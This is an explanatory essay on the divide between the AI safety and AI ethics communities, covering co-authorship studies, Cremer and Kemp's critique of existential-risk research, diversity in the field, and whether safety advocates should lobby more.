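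In a milder critique published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technical research on controlling AI could not make it safe on its own, because the dangers also depend on the people and institutions using it. They observed that companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products while promising large sums for AI safety. Nelson had led the White House science office when it published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles on issues such as discrimination and privacy.

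*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows that what a policy covers depends on how it defines "safety". The *Blueprint* asked developers to prevent discrimination and other harm in ordinary use, while California's SB 1047 mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard without meeting the other. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

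Whether concern about extinction takes attention from such harms is an empirical question. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the *Blueprint*, told *Politico* that Congress would probably act on AI only once before losing interest, so a law on the wrong problem would use up the chance. This fear was reasonable in 2023 but looks weaker now. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Congress was still debating bills on extreme risks more than a year later.

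The best direct evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. Participants shown headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured the immediate effect of a few headlines on the public, so they don't rule out a slower effect on officials or donors.

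One priority can displace another within a single institution. In 2025 the British government explicitly excluded bias from its AI institute's work, mostly to make room for national security, of which extinction risk was only a part. The Senate working group's 2024 plan had a section on protecting people from AI's risks, but Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that its focus on innovation got the headlines. People worried about extreme risks and people worried about present harms may both have lost more attention to economic competition than to each other.

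### Attempts at common ground

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones was a mistake. Governments that learn to regulate today's systems will be better prepared for future ones, and research on explaining a model's decisions can help both a rejected job applicant and someone trying to control a much more capable system.

A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: whether the work is about existing or future AI, whether the effects are immediate or distant, how certain they are, and how extreme. Facial recognition, for example, is existing technology, but its effects could be extreme and long-lasting if it helps a dictator stay in power for decades. The two labels also hide that many disagreements are about how much evidence someone needs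 before acting.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two camps didn't have to settle their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. One person may want a speed limit to save lives, and another to reduce noise. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute and AI Now had very different worries, but both wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Such agreements are easiest while a rule is still broad, but the reasons matter again once officials have to decide which tests come first.

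Another approach is to define AI safety broadly enough to remove the disagreement. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that AI safety includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Gebru's work on errors in facial recognition would then count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field.

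### How often do the two groups work together?

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by its keywords, and each author by their papers. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

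Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. For comparison, 55% of the authors who had worked on only one side were in safety and 45% in ethics. If they had chosen co-authors at random, the share within the same group would have been

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5

or about half. So the preference is strong, but the divide is less complete than the 83.1% suggests, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record.

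Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting the two groups. They found the best-connected 1% of authors on 58% of these chains and took this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which is common in science. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5%.

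The study covers technical conferences and leaves out journals, preprints and think tank reports, so it describes computer scientists better than people who work on governance. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether the groups read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller proposed conference sessions with reviewers from both sides. They also proposed shared tests that would require a model to resist misuse and treat groups of people fairly.

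In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. They describe four ways the two camps can deal with each other: trying to discredit the other side, ignoring it, sharing venues while working separately, or "critical bridging", which means stating disagreements openly and cooperating where possible. They recommend starting with shared problems, such as transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, rather than trying to merge the communities or their philosophies.

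This is more practical than asking people to change their values. However, the comparison used only titles and abstracts, and two papers on "transparency" may have little in common. One might be about explaining to a claimant why she lost her benefits, and the other about looking for signs of deception inside a model.

### How does the community form its beliefs?

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of AI safety as an epistemic community, the term that Haas had used for networks of experts who influence governments. They traced its ideas to effective altruism and research on existential risk, and observed its forums, forecasting sites and competitions. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they did the research, lists the activities they examined:

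- **Online community-building.** Web forums introduce newcomers to the ideas, and career advisers direct them to jobs.
- **Forecasting.** People put numbers on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and others then cite the numbers.
- **Safety research.** Papers turn broad worries into technical problems that someone can work on.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors set a question and pay for the answers they find most useful.

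Members of the community then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which risks making everyone think alike. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and document their tests, so that outsiders can challenge them.

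Other evidence supports the concern. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Talking only to collaborators saves time, but it makes researchers less likely to discover their mistakes.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in as much depth as AI safety, so they can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. The scientists who warned about the ozone layer also shared values and knew one another, but other scientists could measure the ozone, whereas forecasts about future AI are much harder to check.

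### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known criticism from inside the movement is *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), written by two researchers at FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper attacks the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, its term for a combination of transhumanism (the view that there is value in humans becoming something more than human), total utilitarianism (the view that the best world has the largest total wellbeing) and a strong form of longtermism.

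Cremer and Kemp objected mainly to the definition of existential risk. Bostrom had counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a world in which people live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major new technology would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp thought few people would agree. They cited a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

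They also distrusted the arithmetic. Bostrom had considered a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵⁴ people. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would save an expected

10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

This is far more than the number of people alive today, so almost any other good looks trivial by comparison. But the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about the distant future. Cremer and Kemp worried that leaders could use such reasoning to justify emergency powers, and pointed to Bostrom's discussion of a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones to prevent a catastrophe.

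They wanted to separate the study of extinction from the question of which futures are best, and to let ordinary people deliberate about which risks to take. They also asked why researchers who blamed new technology for most of the danger so rarely considered stopping its development. That question seems well judged in hindsight, since the Future of Life Institute called for a pause 15 months later.

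The criticism applies less well to AI governance than to existential risk studies as a whole. Dafoe's agenda listed lasting totalitarianism among its four catastrophes, and GovAI had surveyed the public. People can also oppose an AI disaster that could kill everyone now alive without believing in 10⁵⁴ future people. One defender of longtermism replied that future people can't vote, so ignoring their interests isn't obviously more democratic.

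Cremer described the reaction in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them as likely to disagree. According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to stop publication because they feared losing money from effective altruist funders. Grantmakers, including staff at Open Philanthropy, replied publicly that they would not punish such criticism, and MacAskill offered to help fund more of it. Other readers thought the paper covered too much and often asserted its points without arguing for them.

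Cremer said she didn't know whether the fears were justified. But they could silence people even if no funder ever retaliated, because the work had so few donors that a cautious researcher would not want to risk angering one.

### Who is missing?

Cremer and Kemp observed that most existential risk researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. The largest employers in AI governance are also in Britain and the United States. Good figures on the field's members are scarce, but in a 2020 survey of the effective altruism community, about 70% of respondents were men and three quarters were white. Researchers from Africa, Latin America and South Asia have been a small minority. A few newer programmes, such as ILINA in Nairobi, train people to work on AI governance in their own regions.

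AI ethics has a similar problem. Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues examined 128 papers published at its leading conference between 2018 and 2022 and found that 84% drew their participants only from Western countries.

The imbalance affects which proposals seem reasonable. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries would restrict trade with any state that failed to meet its standards. A government with few AI experts might have little say in writing those standards and might struggle to prove that it met them. Someone from such a country would probably notice this problem sooner than a researcher in Oxford. But adding a few people from poorer countries won't help much if the same donors still choose the research questions.

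### Too much research and too little advocacy?

Some members of the field think its main mistake was to spend years talking mostly to experts. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. In 2025, as the group was running out of money, he argued that funders supported too many researchers and too few people who could get a law passed. His group stood to benefit if funders agreed, but he was describing a real gap, because a detailed proposal does little good if no legislator feels pressure to adopt it.

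Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related criticism that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. The number and length of the community's emails don't help. One supporter counted nine about AI safety in a single week, averaging 2,699 words each.

Muehlhauser disagreed in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a collection of short forum posts. He credited people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, and called public argument "a small portion of the needed work", which he thought might be necessary but was far from sufficient.

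His view made sense when hardly anybody knew which laws would help. It became less convincing after 2023, when legislators had actual bills to choose between and the companies were lobbying them. Biden's order also showed the weakness of relying on insiders. Trump could revoke it on his first day partly because few voters cared enough to defend it.
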